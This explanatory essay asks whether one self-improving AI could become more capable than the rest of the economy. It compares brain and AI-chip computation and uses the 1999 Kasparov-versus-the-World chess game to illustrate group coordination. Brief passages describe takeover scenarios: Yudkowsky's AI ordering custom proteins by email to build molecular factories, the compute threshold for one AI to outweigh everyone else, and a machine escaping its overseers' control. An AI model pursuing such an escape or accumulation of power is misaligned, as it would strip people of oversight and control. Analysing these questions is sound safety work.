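# Can one self-improving AI become more capable than the whole human economy?

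## The argument that the economy already outperforms any AI

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI that can do any cognitive task at least as well as a human. Designing AI is a cognitive task, so an AGI could design a successor that is better at designing AI, and that successor could design a better one still. In recursive self-improvement, each improvement to a system makes it better at producing the next. An intelligence explosion is recursive self-improvement that speeds up and carries AI far past human ability. Computer scientists, economists and philosophers have argued for decades over whether one could happen and whether it could produce a single AI more capable than all the world's people, firms and other machines together.

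The best-known version of the idea comes from the British mathematician Irving John Good. His 1965 paper *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Machine design is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can, and those machines could design better ones still. Good inferred that human intelligence would fall far behind, and that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it was docile enough to tell people how to keep it under control. Quotations of the passage sometimes omit that condition. Good had already sketched the loop in a 1959 report, where, in a passage quoted by Stafforini, he wrote that the outcome could be utopia or the extermination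 of the human race.

An early economic objection came from B. V. Bowden, who said on British television in August 1962 that there was no point in building a machine with the intelligence of a man, because people can make human brains more easily in the usual way. Good granted that a machine of ordinary intellect would not pay, but thought it fairly probable that twice the money would then buy an ultraintelligent one. To value such a machine, Good took an estimate that the economist John Maynard Keynes had been worth at least £100,000 million to the world and suggested a "megakeynes", a million times as much. That is £10^17, or roughly a thousand times what the world economy now produces in a year. Good added that it was uncertain whether the value would be positive or negative.

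### The opposing argument

Good's definition sets the machine beside one person at a time. But no one person can design and manufacture a modern computer chip, or feed a city. Those who doubt that AGI would change very much start from this fact, and their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Capability, meaning the ability to achieve a wide range of goals, belongs to the whole system of people, tools and institutions, and not to any one mind within it.
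2. That system already improves itself, because people use the best existing tools to make the next ones.
3. One more mind, even a very good one, adds little to the system, because scarce inputs other than thinking hold back its output.
4. Therefore AGI will raise the pace of progress only modestly, and no single AI will outgrow the rest.

The conclusion has two halves, and it is possible to accept one and reject the other.

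The physicist David Deutsch gave the shortest version of this argument in his book *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011). He saw no reason to treat AI as an exceptional technology, since "we already have billions of humans". This is almost exactly premise 3, since it treats an AGI as another person in a world that has plenty of them. The forum page *Criticisms of intelligence explosion* quotes the remark and counters that digital minds have three advantages over a few more people: they are faster, they are easy to copy, and the copies can work towards one goal. Deutsch's remark does seem to assume that one AGI counts as only one person, which is doubtful.

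A 2010 essay by the software engineer Ramez Naam, quoted at length in the philosopher Magnus Vinding's *When Machines Improve Machines*, gives premise 2 more support. Naam argued that greater-than-human intelligences already exist in the form of groups of people who work together through electronic networks, with software and vast stores of recorded knowledge, and advance science in ways that no unaided person could. Some of these groups, such as the chipmaker Intel, use their own products to design better ones. None has improved itself far beyond the rest of the world, which Naam explained by saying that negative feedback tends to slow positive feedback in nature and in business. Vinding adds that even the largest such companies are tiny parts of the world economy and depend on it entirely.

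The forum post *We shouldn't fear superintelligence because it already exists* makes the same point about markets. It measures intelligence by the ability to produce goods and services, and by that measure people who trade are more intelligent than the same people unorganised. A group may only do more of the same work, or it may gain new abilities. AI Impacts' *Coordinated human action as example of superhuman intelligence* gives an example of each: ten therapists can see ten times as many patients as one, whereas a hospital can treat kinds of illness that no one person in it could treat. The hospital gains these abilities from the way its staff divide the work.

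The economist Glen Weyl, of Microsoft Research, sees that second kind of gain throughout history. He told a Harvard audience in November 2025 that superintelligence has existed for thousands of years in corporations, democracies, religions and cultures, according to the Harvard Gazette's *Rethinking — and reframing — superintelligence*. One of his examples was Kaizen, a Japanese system of factory management. Managers could not teach every worker everything about making a car, so they chose a few facts about the wider process to pass on, and the workers then found better ways to do their own steps.

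Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026) give the fullest statement of premise 1 in *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*. They call the idea that a single mind will bootstrap itself to godlike intelligence "almost certainly wrong". They argue that earlier leaps in intelligence came from new social units rather than better individual brains: larger primate groups, then language, then writing, law and bureaucracy. A Sumerian scribe who kept the grain accounts did not understand their role in the economy, and the system as a whole was in practice more intelligent than the scribe. They expect the next leap to come from eight billion people dealing with hundreds of billions of AI agents, and eventually trillions.

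Their more surprising evidence comes from inside reasoning models, which are language models that write out intermediate steps before they answer. In an earlier study, the same group examined two of them, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, and found that the written steps often resemble a debate in which distinct points of view are questioned, checked and reconciled. The researchers then primed and amplified this pattern, and concluded from the results that it helps make the models accurate on hard problems. Nobody had trained the models to argue with themselves, but training that rewarded only correct answers made the pattern more common.

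This is good evidence that reasoning is social, but much weaker evidence that no single AI will outgrow the rest, and it may even count against that claim. If strong reasoning requires a society, and one model can produce a society inside itself, then one AI can have what is attributed to the collective in premise 1. Evans and colleagues themselves describe agents that copy themselves, divide a task among the copies and recombine the results.

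### Two models of growth

Vinding traces much of the disagreement to an ambiguity in the word "intelligence". It can mean individual cognitive abilities, such as those an IQ test samples, or the ability to achieve a wide range of goals, which is capability in the sense used in premise 1. Thinking contributes to capability, but constructing a large building or flying to the Moon also takes cranes, steel, fuel and suppliers. People disagree about how much thinking contributes, and Vinding uses two models to describe the extremes.

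Under Model 1, human cognitive ability is by far the main bottleneck to progress, meaning that its scarcity limits total output however plentiful the other inputs are. Once AI surpasses people in enough cognitive skills, this limit disappears and the economy may double in months or weeks. Under Model 2, thinking is one scarce input among many, alongside energy, factories, instruments and materials, so AI could surpass every human cognitive skill while growth stayed close to its old trend. Vinding argues that if a million times as many agents suddenly set to work on better software, hardware production and energy would soon limit their progress. Whether an intelligence explosion is possible would then depend on whether the economy as a whole can grow explosively.

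Vinding prefers Model 2. He calls each piece of evidence for it weak, but finds the evidence fairly compelling as a whole. Human brains are no larger than they were 20,000 years ago, so the growth since then must have come from tools and culture. Computers have been far better than humans at arithmetic since about 1950, yet world economic growth fell from above 5 per cent a year in the 1960s to about 3 per cent in the 2010s. Electric motors and power lines are already around 90 per cent efficient, which leaves little room for improvement. By the early 2020s, the performance of the fastest supercomputers had dropped well below its earlier trend.

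Some of this evidence is out of date, and some was always weak. Slower population growth accounts for much of the fall in world growth. The efficiency figures are selective. A heat pump working across a difference of 10°C, for example, could in theory deliver thirty units of heat for each unit of electricity, but current ones deliver about four. On hardware, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) find in *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report, that computing power per dollar has risen about 1.5-fold a year for six decades. Including larger investment and more efficient algorithms, they estimate that effective computing power for AI grows about tenfold a year. On brains, Yudkowsky (2013) observes in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* that people have never been able to use the gains from technology to make their brains bigger or faster. Because brains stayed constant throughout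 the historical record, the record is weak evidence about what happens when minds improve too.

The long history of superhuman software without an explosion is at most weak evidence for Model 2, because partial automation produces a bounded gain under either model. Suppose that a research project has a hundred steps of equal length, and that machines come to do ninety of them instantly. The project now runs ten times as fast, and further progress on those ninety steps will not speed it up, because people still do the other ten. Now suppose that AI takes over those ten as well. If all ten consist of thinking, the limit disappears. If five of them are experiments or factory work that thought cannot shorten, the project ends up twenty times as fast as at the start and gets no faster. The models differ over the size of the part that thinking cannot shorten, which one cannot infer from the record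 of a world in which people still did many of the steps.

### What counts as one AI

Premise 3 concerns "one more mind", so it matters what counts as one. Here, a single AI means one model, including all its running copies, acting towards shared goals. Genewein and colleagues also count this way, since their artificial superintelligence (ASI) may consist of millions of instances that deal with the world in parallel. Anyone with the hardware can copy a program perfectly, including its memory, whereas a firm that wants another engineer has to find and pay one, then wait while they learn the job. If all the copies count as one AI, Deutsch's comparison of one AGI with billions of humans is a comparison between two populations.

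The forum essay *Your Left Brain Doesn't Trade With Your Right* objects to economists who apply their standard tools to AGI, and to the view that most innovation comes from cooperation and competition between people rather than from lone genius. As its title suggests, parts of one mind have no need to bargain with each other, so it would be odd to treat the AI's copies as separate parties merely because they run on separate chips.

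A system counts as a single AI only if its parts share goals, and a real system may not meet this condition. If a thousand rival firms rent the same model and use it to compete with one another, the copies are not a single AI, however alike they are. Yudkowsky, who uses the word "agency" to include well-coordinated groups, describes a scenario in which a large machine cannot move information internally fast enough and splits into pieces with their own local goals. Each piece would then be a separate AI, and the others would belong to the rest of the economy, which is all the people, firms, machines and other AIs in the world apart from the single AI under discussion.

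### Fast growth, in one place or in many

Yudkowsky, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is the best-known defender of the view that one AI could become far more capable than everyone else. He frames the issue using a number k from nuclear physics, where it is the average number of new neutrons that one neutron leads to. For AI, k is loosely how much further improvement each improvement yields. If k is below one, self-improvement dies out. If it is slightly above one, the result is steady growth like that of the world economy. If it is far above one and the gains come back quickly, the result is an explosion.

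He also fairly states the opposing view that a single AI would be insignificant compared with an economy of more than seven billion people, and would contribute only a tiny fraction of progress in computer science. He replies that civilisation applies very little of its total brainpower to any one problem. Most people are not scientists, and scientists spend years relearning what others already know and can share their thoughts only through speech and writing.

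Even if all of that is right, it answers only half of premise 3. Thinking may be scarcer than the number of people suggests, but premise 3 also claims that other inputs are scarce. Yudkowsky answers that claim with a scenario but no evidence. In his scenario, the AI learns to predict the structure of proteins, orders custom ones by email from commercial laboratories, and builds molecular factories out of them. DeepMind's AlphaFold has since largely solved the prediction step, and no molecular factories have followed. This is only weak evidence for many bottlenecks, because AlphaFold is a narrow tool that doesn't make or carry out plans.

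The philosopher Nick Bostrom is on the same side of the debate. Wikipedia's article *Superintelligence* quotes his definition of a superintelligence as an intellect that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in virtually all domains of interest. His book *Superintelligence* (2014) distinguishes three forms. A speed superintelligence can do whatever a human mind can do, but much faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller minds whose joint performance, across many very general fields, far exceeds that of any existing system. A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and vastly superior in the quality of its thinking. One AI with many fast copies could have all three advantages.

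The collective form shows that Bostrom accepted that groups can be superintelligent. But he required a superintelligence to outperform today's systems, which excludes today's corporations and markets by definition. Naam and Weyl apply the word to anything that outperforms a single person, so the dispute over whether superintelligence "already exists" is partly about what the word means. Genewein and colleagues also require much more than outperforming one person. Their ASI must outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem with the technology of 2010. Such a group is about the size of a research field or a large corporation, which is still a very small part of humanity.

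The economist Robin Hanson and the engineer Eric Drexler, known for his work on nanotechnology, belong to neither camp. Both think explosive growth is quite likely, and both expect it to come from a broad economy of AI systems rather than a single one. Hanson has forecast that the world economy's doubling time could fall to between a month and a year. At 3 per cent annual growth, the economy doubles in about 23 years. If it doubled every month, it would grow about four-thousandfold in a year. Hanson therefore rejects the conclusion that AGI will change the pace of growth only modestly, but he accepts that no single AI will outgrow the rest of the economy, partly because he thinks a system gains more by trading than by making everything itself.

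Hanson and Yudkowsky debated this question online in late 2008. Yudkowsky later described a key issue between them as whether improvements stay with the project that makes them. He expects a single winner if the leading projects are few and secretive, if their designs differ too much for one to borrow from another, and if the last stretch of progress is so fast that a one-week lead is decisive. If AIs can easily trade their discoveries, and a developer earns more by selling an innovation than by keeping it, many systems advance together.

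### A part and the whole that contains it

Tony Prescott, a robotics researcher at the University of Sheffield, objects in *The AI Singularity and Runaway Human Intelligence* (2013) that writers on the subject compare AI with the average person. He argues that they should compare it with the collective intelligence of humanity, enhanced by all its technology, including AI. On this view, an advance in AI also advances the culture that made it, so AI can hardly outpace that culture.

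Because the economy includes the AI, the claim that the AI cannot be more capable than the whole economy is trivial. If A is the capability of the AI and R is that of the rest of the economy, A is smaller than A + R whenever R is above zero. This would hold even if the AI did nearly everything and people nearly nothing. The fair comparison is between the AI and the rest of the economy.

The other claim, that whatever raises A also raises R, could be false. Yudkowsky gives an example on each side. China has grown faster than Australia because it can cheaply import knowledge that others have already produced, but chimpanzees never caught up with the ancestors of humans because useful mutations did not cross from one species to the other. An AI's discoveries might spread as industrial knowledge does, or stay with the AI as mutations stay within a species, depending on secrecy, law and how easily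 others can use what the AI finds. They might also spread among AIs but not to people, since nobody can install a better learning algorithm in a human brain. R would then keep pace with A while the human share of R shrank, which would give little support to Prescott's hope that what is good for AI will also be good for people.

An AI that starts with a thousandth of the capability of the rest of the economy has to double about ten more times than the rest does to catch up. If every gain spreads immediately and fully, the AI never starts to catch up. If gains spread slowly, the difference between the two growth rates determines how fast the gap closes. Capability has no agreed unit, so in practice comparisons have to use proxies such as computing power, knowledge, output or success in war.

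### Three separate questions

The debate often treats three questions as one. The first is whether a single AI can become more capable than any person or firm. Premises 1 to 3 don't rule this out, and Naam's examples, if anything, make it easier to believe, since they show that systems far more capable than a person can exist and improve themselves.

Whether a single AI can become more capable than everyone else combined is a much harder question, and the argument's premises give good reason to doubt that it can. The AI would have to grow faster than the rest of the economy for a long time, keep enough of its discoveries to itself, and obtain or replace the physical inputs that others control. Yudkowsky thinks this is likely, but Hanson does not, and neither do Evans and colleagues.

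An AI may not need to outgrow everyone else to be dangerous. Evans and colleagues worry that the idea of one supreme mind leads to policies against a technology that may never exist. Yet they want governments to build AI systems that check other AI systems, because they expect trouble from AIs that are nowhere near supreme. Vinding likewise holds that a world of many bottlenecks carries serious risks, including that a bad state of affairs becomes permanent. Good's proviso was about control, and a machine can escape the control of the people responsible for it while remaining far less capable than the rest of the world combined.

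## Human brains and AI chips: comparing total computation

Computing power is the easiest proxy for capability to add up. Brains and chips both process information, and in principle we can measure both in arithmetic operations per second, or FLOP/s. If the world's brains together compute far more than any AI's chips, then the AI is a long way from matching humanity by sheer quantity of thought. The hardest part of the calculation is deciding what figure to use for the brain.

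### How much computation a brain does

The brain has no specification sheet listing its speed, so Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, asked how fast a computer would have to be to do any cognitive task that a brain can, given the right software. Joseph Carlsmith, a philosopher by training, wrote the report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. He consulted more than thirty experts and considered four methods of estimating the speed.

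Carlsmith relies most on the mechanistic method, which starts from the brain's own signals. Neurons send electrical pulses, called spikes, to other neurons across junctions called synapses. A brain has roughly 10^14 to 10^15 synapses, and a neuron fires on average between once every ten seconds and once a second, so 10^13 to 10^15 spikes arrive at synapses each second. If a computer needs between 1 and 100 operations to reproduce the effect of each arrival, the total is between 10^13 and 10^17 FLOP/s. Carlsmith argues that this is also enough to cover learning, and that the brain's other kinds of signal would add little. The estimate depends on that last claim, which some of the experts found reasonable and others doubted.

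The central figure of 10^15 FLOP/s is Carlsmith's best-guess median for one type of brain model. He thinks it more likely than not that 10^15 FLOP/s is enough to match the brain.

The functional method takes a part of the brain whose job machines can already roughly do, such as the retina or the visual cortex, and scales up the computation those machines use to the whole brain. Carlsmith gives this method less weight, because the retina may be unlike the rest of the brain and nobody knows exactly what the visual cortex does. He treats the results for the visual cortex as weak evidence that the mechanistic range isn't far too low.

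The limit method gives an upper bound. Landauer's principle, a law of physics, sets a minimum for the heat released by erasing one bit of information. The brain runs on about 20 watts, which at body temperature is enough for at most 7×10^21 erasures a second. If each arithmetic operation requires at least one erasure, the brain cannot do the equivalent of more than 7×10^21 operations a second. Carlsmith doesn't consider the argument airtight, but he puts the chance that a computer would need more than 10^21 FLOP/s to match the brain at under 10 per cent. He mentions his fourth method, which works from the rate at which signals travel around the brain, only briefly and did not check it.

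These figures are amounts of computation that would probably be enough, but a better program might need much less. The true requirement could be well below the range, because it is easier to show that an amount is enough than to show that nothing smaller would be. The range could also be too low, because Carlsmith suspects that the experts he spoke to leaned towards low figures.

### Eight billion brains

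At 10^15 FLOP/s per brain, the central estimate, 8 billion people have a combined 8×10^24 FLOP/s. AI computing power is usually measured against Nvidia's H100 chip, which performs about 10^15 FLOP/s on 16-bit numbers. An H100-equivalent is that much computing power from any chip. On the central estimate, one brain therefore matches about one H100, and humanity matches about 8 billion. The low estimate gives 80 million H100s for humanity, and the high estimate gives 800 billion.

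According to *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, chipmakers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, of which perhaps 16 million were running. The stock tripled that year, so about 13 million of the 20 million were new. Josh You finds in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* that the computing power sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If that growth rate holds for 2026 as a whole, chipmakers will sell another 33 million that year, for a total of about 53 million, or one H100-equivalent for every 150 people.

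Google owns more of this computing power than anyone else. Epoch AI's *Who owns the world's compute?* puts its share at around a quarter of everything sold since 2022. If Google has kept that share, it now has about 13 million H100-equivalents. The largest single data centre is Colossus 2 in Memphis, Tennessee, owned by Elon Musk's company SpaceXAI. Epoch AI rates it at 1.475 million H100-equivalents. OpenAI's site at Abilene, Texas, is second, with just over a million.

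On the central estimate, the whole AI industry has less than 1 per cent of humanity's computing power. Humanity has 600 times as much as Google and more than 5,000 times as much as Colossus 2. On the low estimate, the industry would already have two-thirds of the human total, but Google would have only a sixth. The margins of error in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* database are mostly about a factor of 1.5 either way, too little to change these conclusions. No single AI now has as much raw computation as humanity, unless a brain needs even less than Carlsmith's lowest figure.

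### When the chips would overtake the brains

The number of human brains hardly changes from year to year, while the stock of AI chips grows about 2.5-fold. On the central brain estimate, total human computation is 150 times that of the world's chips at the end of 2026. With chips growing 2.5-fold a year, they would catch up in about five and a half years (2.5^5.5 ≈ 150), around mid-2032.

The table below repeats this calculation for the three brain estimates. It assumes that Google's share of the total stays at a quarter, and that the record for the largest data centre keeps doubling every seven months, as Epoch AI finds it has since August 2024.

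| | H100-equivalents at the end of 2026 | Growth per year | Overtakes all brains at 10^13 FLOP/s each | At 10^15 | At 10^17 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All AI chips | 53 million | 2.5× | mid-2027 | mid-2032 | mid-2037 |
| Google | 13 million | 2.5× | end of 2028 | end of 2033 | end of 2038 |
| Largest data centre | 1.5 million | 3.3× | spring 2030 | early 2034 | early 2038 |

Carlsmith's range spans a factor of ten thousand, which corresponds to ten years at this rate of growth, since a factor of a hundred takes five. An error of a factor of 1.5 in the number of chips moves the dates by about five months. If the stock kept tripling every year, as it did in 2025, the central date for the world's chips would move from mid-2032 to mid-2031.

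The growth rate is the weak point in this projection, because spending on chips would have to keep rising to sustain it. Epoch AI expects spending on AI chips and data centres to approach $1 trillion a year in 2026, almost 1 per cent of world output. Computing power per dollar improves by about 30 per cent a year, so spending has to grow about 1.9-fold a year for sales of computing power to grow 2.5-fold. At that rate, spending would reach around $50 trillion a year in 2032, nearly half of current world output. For the 2037 date, annual spending would have to be more than ten times current world output.

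The later dates therefore depend on the explosive economic growth of Model 1, so anyone who prefers Model 2 has no reason to accept them. If spending instead stayed at its 2026 level and only the chips improved, the world's chips would overtake human brains in about 2042 on the central estimate, or a little later if we account for old chips wearing out. On the low estimate, they would still overtake brains in 2027, because so little further growth is needed.

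The bottom row of the table is the least reliable. If its trend is extended to 2038, one data centre would hold more than half of the world's AI computing power. Builders' plans already fall behind the trend. The largest site on Epoch AI's schedule for January 2028 is Meta's Hyperion, at 3.7 million H100-equivalents, whereas the table's growth rate would give nearly 5 million by then.

### Brains at work

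Counting every brain around the clock overstates how much human computation goes into economic work, since people spend most of their time asleep, at leisure, at school or in retirement. If 3.5 billion people each work 40 of the week's 168 hours, their combined effort equals that of about 830 million brains working nonstop, roughly a tenth of the earlier total. On the central estimate, the world's chips would pass that level at the end of 2029 instead of mid-2032.

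But if we count only people's working hours, we should count only the chips' working hours too. Training a model is more like schooling than work, and Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) reports that in 2025 OpenAI used about half its computing power for research and training and the other half to run models for users. If half of all chips count as working, the date moves back to autumn 2030.

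The world has very roughly 10 million full-time researchers, who together work as many hours as 2.4 million brains running nonstop. The stock of AI chips passed 2.4 million H100-equivalents early in 2024 and is now more than twenty times as large. Google alone has over five times as much computing power as the world's researchers use at work.

AI does a growing share of research, but nowhere near twenty times as much as people do. One reason is that most chips are used for other things. For example, third-party estimates cited by Epoch AI suggest that Meta was using about half of its chips in mid-2025 to choose posts and advertisements for its users. A brain may also be equivalent to far more than 10^15 FLOP/s. At 10^17, the researchers' brains would be equivalent to 240 million H100s, and the chips would not catch up until the second half of 2028. Or today's software may get less thinking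 out of each operation than a brain does. We can't tell from the researchers' case which of these matters most, but it is a reason not to treat a date in the table as the date on which AI can do the work.

### The same operations, better or worse used

How useful an operation is depends heavily on the task. If everyone alive multiplied two three-digit numbers every ten seconds, together they would do 800 million multiplications a second. A single H100 does about a million times as many. Measured by arithmetic alone, one chip is more capable than all of humanity, because people cannot use most of the brain's 10^15 FLOP/s for multiplication. For a task such as comforting a frightened child, humans might have an equally large advantage.

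People disagree about whether the brain's computation overstates or understates what general intelligence requires. The forum post *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* argues that it is a good upper bound for human-level AI, and lowers Carlsmith's estimates a little. The post cites Yudkowsky's claim that such an AI could run on extremely little hardware, and a forecast from the prediction site Metaculus that it will need orders of magnitude more than the post suggests. If Yudkowsky is right, the world's AI chips could already run more human-level AIs than there are people, and only the software is missing.

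Chip sales figures don't capture improvements in software, which have been rapid. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reports a finding by David Roodman and Luke Emberson that the cost of a fixed level of AI performance has fallen about 13-fold a year over the past three years. Better chips account for only a small part of that. Most of the rest must come from more efficient models and better use of the hardware, though price competition may have helped. Human brains have had no comparable improvement. But the finding concerns a fixed level of performance. The newest models remain expensive, and they are the ones that matter for whether AI can do what the best people do.

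Operations per second are also a poor guide to what a chip can do when it runs a model for users. The chip has to fetch the model's parameters from memory for each step, and it often waits for them. Carlsmith gives the example of Eugene Izhikevich's brain simulation, in which the computers had no room for the 10,000 terabytes of synaptic strengths, so the program regenerated the brain's anatomy at every time step. AI chips have been improving in this respect. Jason Li, in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, finds that the world's capacity to run AI agents (models that work through tasks in many steps, using software tools) grew 4.6-fold in a year when raw computing power grew 2.6-fold. If Li's measure is the better one and the faster growth continues, the central date in the table is too late by a couple of years.

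### From chips to hours of work

Another way to compare is to leave out the brain and ask how many copies of a current model a company could run. One example is Anthropic running Claude Fable 5, which it released in June 2026.

1. *Chips.* Anthropic used about 1.2 million H100-equivalents in December 2025, by Epoch AI's median estimate, with a likely range from 0.8 to 1.7 million. Josh You, in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, gives the growth in money terms. If the chips grew at the same rate in 2026, Anthropic has about 4.8 million by the end of the year.
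2. *Chips per copy.* Li estimates, in work that Stewart also summarises, that the AI chips shipped from 2025 to 2027 could run 30 to 60 million agents at once on Claude Fable 5. The growth rates above imply shipments of about 130 million H100-equivalents over those three years, so each running copy takes up two to four.
3. *Share of chips that serve the model.* Suppose that this is half, as it was at OpenAI in 2025. The company can then run 0.6 to 1.2 million copies at once.
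4. *Hours.* A copy can run for all 168 hours of the week. Together the copies put in 100 to 200 million hours a week, as many as 2.5 to 5 million people in full-time jobs.

The world's 3.5 billion workers put in about 140 billion hours a week, so Anthropic's copies would add about 0.1 per cent to that total. This fits premise 3 of the sceptics' argument fairly well.

The second step also gives a rough check on Carlsmith's estimate for the brain. A copy of a leading model occupies chips with a peak speed of 2 to 4×10^15 FLOP/s, which is close to his central figure. The match is partly a coincidence, because the chips spend much of their time waiting for data from memory, and it doesn't show whether the copy is as capable as a person.

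The result depends heavily on the choice of model. Li estimates that the same chips could run 1.9 billion agents using DeepSeek V4 Pro, a much cheaper Chinese model, or about fifteen copies for each H100. Half of Anthropic's chips could then run 35 million copies, which would work as many hours as nearly 150 million full-time workers. The United States had 135 million full-time workers in 2024, according to BlueDot Impact, an organisation that runs courses on AI safety. Depending on the model, the same hardware could therefore match a large company's workforce or a large country's. In October 2025 Epoch AI reached a similarly wide range for OpenAI, estimating that it had the hardware for about 7 million "digital workers", with a 90 per cent interval from 400,000 to 300 million.

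An hour of a model's running time can produce much more or much less than an hour of human work. On some tasks, such as writing a page of routine code, a copy does in a minute what takes a person an hour. On others it fails however long it runs, and it can't do manual work on its own. Epoch AI stresses that its digital workers could do only the tasks that AI can already perform, and could not take over 7 million people's jobs. A million copies would also do less than a million times the work of one, because some tasks have to wait for others to finish.

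### The other chips

So far the comparison has set chips against people. But the rest of the economy includes every other AI as well as every person, so a single AI has to outdo the brains and its rivals' chips together. This makes a large difference to the dates. Let C be the computing power of all AI chips, H that of all human brains, and s the share of C that runs the one AI. The AI has more than everyone else combined when

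sC > H + (1 − s)C, or equivalently (2s − 1)C > H.

If s is a half or less, the left side of the second inequality is zero or negative, and the condition fails however many chips the world makes. Google's quarter of the chips would therefore never be enough, and the table's dates for Google are for overtaking people only. With 60 per cent of the chips, an AI would need the world's total to reach five times the human figure. At current growth, that happens in early 2034 on the central brain estimate, about two years after the world's chips as a whole overtake human brains. Counting ordinary computers and phones, which Epoch AI leaves out, would raise the threshold further.

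No company has close to a majority of AI chips. Google owned roughly 5 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, but it rents many of them out and uses others for products such as recommendations. Epoch AI estimates that Google's AI laboratory, DeepMind, used only about 1.6 million. OpenAI used about 1.7 million, or 11 per cent of the chips then running.

A company's share of the world's AI chips can change quickly, though. OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15 to 20 per cent of the world's running AI chips at the end of 2025, and both were growing faster than the industry. In an illustration by Epoch AI, the two start with a combined 20 per cent, and their chips quadruple every year while the world's triple. Within five years they have about 80 per cent. Even then, one company would have a majority only if the other had much less, and copies of its AI that worked for rival customers would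 not count as parts of a single AI.

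## Kasparov against the World: memory and communication in a group

The total FLOP/s of the world's brains gives a fair idea of humanity's thinking power only if people can combine their thoughts. A chess game from 1999 gives some idea of how well they can. Garry Kasparov, then the strongest player in the world, played over the internet against a team that anyone could join and that chose its moves by vote. Microsoft (1999), which hosted the game, counted more than 58,000 voters from over 75 countries. Kasparov won in 62 moves, after four months, and said he had never put as much effort into any other game.

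### How the World chose its moves

Kasparov had the white pieces and made a move every 48 hours. Microsoft recruited four coaches for the World, all strong players aged between 14 and 19 but much weaker than Kasparov. Each coach recommended a reply and gave reasons. Voters then had 18 hours to choose any legal move, and the World played the move with the most votes. Voters could also argue about the position on a forum.

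About 5,000 people voted on a typical move. *The Kasparov-World Match* (Marko and Haworth, 1999) reports that 90 to 95 per cent of voters saw only the coaches' recommendations. Peter Marko was well placed to know because he was the forum's volunteer editor. The serious analysis came from a core of 10 to 20 regulars.

In 1996 the former world champion Anatoly Karpov had easily beaten a team of internet voters. In *Kasparov versus the World*, the physicist Michael Nielsen attributes the difference between the two games to coordination, which he credits mostly to Irina Krush, one of the coaches, who was 15. She read the forum, corresponded with stronger players and maintained a public analysis tree, a branching record of possible moves and replies with the best arguments for and against each line. Contributors could see which lines others had already refuted and work on something else. From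 move 10 to move 50 the World played Krush's recommendation every time, even when the other three coaches agreed on a different move.

Krush and Regan (1999), in *The Greatest Game in the History of Chess*, describe the origins of some of these moves. Krush found the World's tenth move, which nobody had played in a recorded game, while studying positions on a pocket chess set. She showed it to her trainers, posted it on the forum and emailed another coach, who also recommended it, and it won the vote. Kasparov called it a great move. At move 16, the Russian grandmaster Alexander Khalifman corrected one of her assessments by email, and she changed her recommendation after analysing the position with a trainer. During the game, Khalifman won the world title of FIDE, the international chess federation, so Krush was passing on ideas from a far stronger player.

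Thousands of amateurs voted without ruining this work, although Nielsen reports that 2.4 per cent of the votes on one move were for illegal moves. A comment under Nielsen's essay explains why such votes did little harm. A typical position has about thirty legal moves. If half of 5,000 voters choose among them at random, each move gets about 80 of their votes. If the other half divide evenly between two sensible moves, those two get about 1,250 more each. Random errors cancel out in this way, but errors that many voters share do not. At move 47, 15 per cent of voters wanted to hold on to a knight for a few more moves, which would have lost the game.

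A vote also carries little information. One bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely, so a choice among thirty moves carries about five bits (log₂ 30 ≈ 4.9). Those bits show which move the voter prefers but not why, and the vote of someone who has found a refutation counts the same as the vote of someone who guessed. Kasparov's opponents could share their reasons through the forum and the analysis tree, while Karpov's had no comparable way to do so.

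### Where the World went wrong

After move 50 each side had a queen, Kasparov had one pawn and the World had two, and the position was a draw with best play. Then the coordination began to fail. At move 51 the forum wanted to move the king into the corner, but a pawn move won by 39 per cent to 34. Some people boasted that they had stuffed the ballot. Microsoft replied that this was impossible. To show that it could be done, a team member called Martin Sims single-handedly produced 5 per cent of the vote for a hopeless queen sacrifice. At move 52 the voters narrowly rejected the forum's choice again. At move 58 Krush's recommendation reached Microsoft late because of email trouble, and the World chose a move that the forum's analysts knew would lose quickly. The disgusted team then voted to give away its queen, and Microsoft threw out that vote for ballot stuffing.

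The World still had a draw after moves 51 and 52, as computers showed when they later solved the endgame. Marko and Haworth, writing within weeks of the game and before the endgame was solved, thought the vote at move 52 had probably weakened the World's position most. The World lost the draw at move 54, when it sacrificed a pawn on the recommendation of Krush and the forum. The other three coaches had suggested two different queen moves, either of which would have held the draw. Computer tables for positions with fewer pieces helped mislead the analysts. By move 58 Kasparov had a theoretical win whatever the World did, so the late email only shortened the World's resistance.

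On the move that mattered most, the voters did listen to their best-informed members, although the usual moral of the game is that they should have. Sending everyone's ideas through one person kept the World's play coherent for forty moves, but it also meant that a mistake by that person and her circle became the whole team's mistake.

Kasparov consulted two other players and used chess computers. He also read the World's forum throughout the game, so he knew what his opponents were planning. But he often couldn't tell who was winning. Marko and Haworth report that he did not find the route to a win in his first analysis after the game.

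### Why abilities do not add up

Nielsen concludes that the World played better than any of its members could have, and arguably better than any player in history apart from Kasparov at his peak. A tournament player who commented on the essay gives the credit to Krush and Khalifman, with a crowd that mostly had the sense to follow them. Kasparov's rating was only about 150 points above Khalifman's and 300 to 400 above Krush's. Under the rating formula, a player who is *d* points stronger should score

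1 / (1 + 10^(−*d*/400))

points per game, with a draw counting as half. That is 0.70 against Khalifman and 0.85 to 0.91 against Krush, so a close game was never out of the question. The slow pace also helped the World, because everyone could look up openings and move the pieces around on a real board, where Kasparov's unusual power to calculate in his head counted for less.

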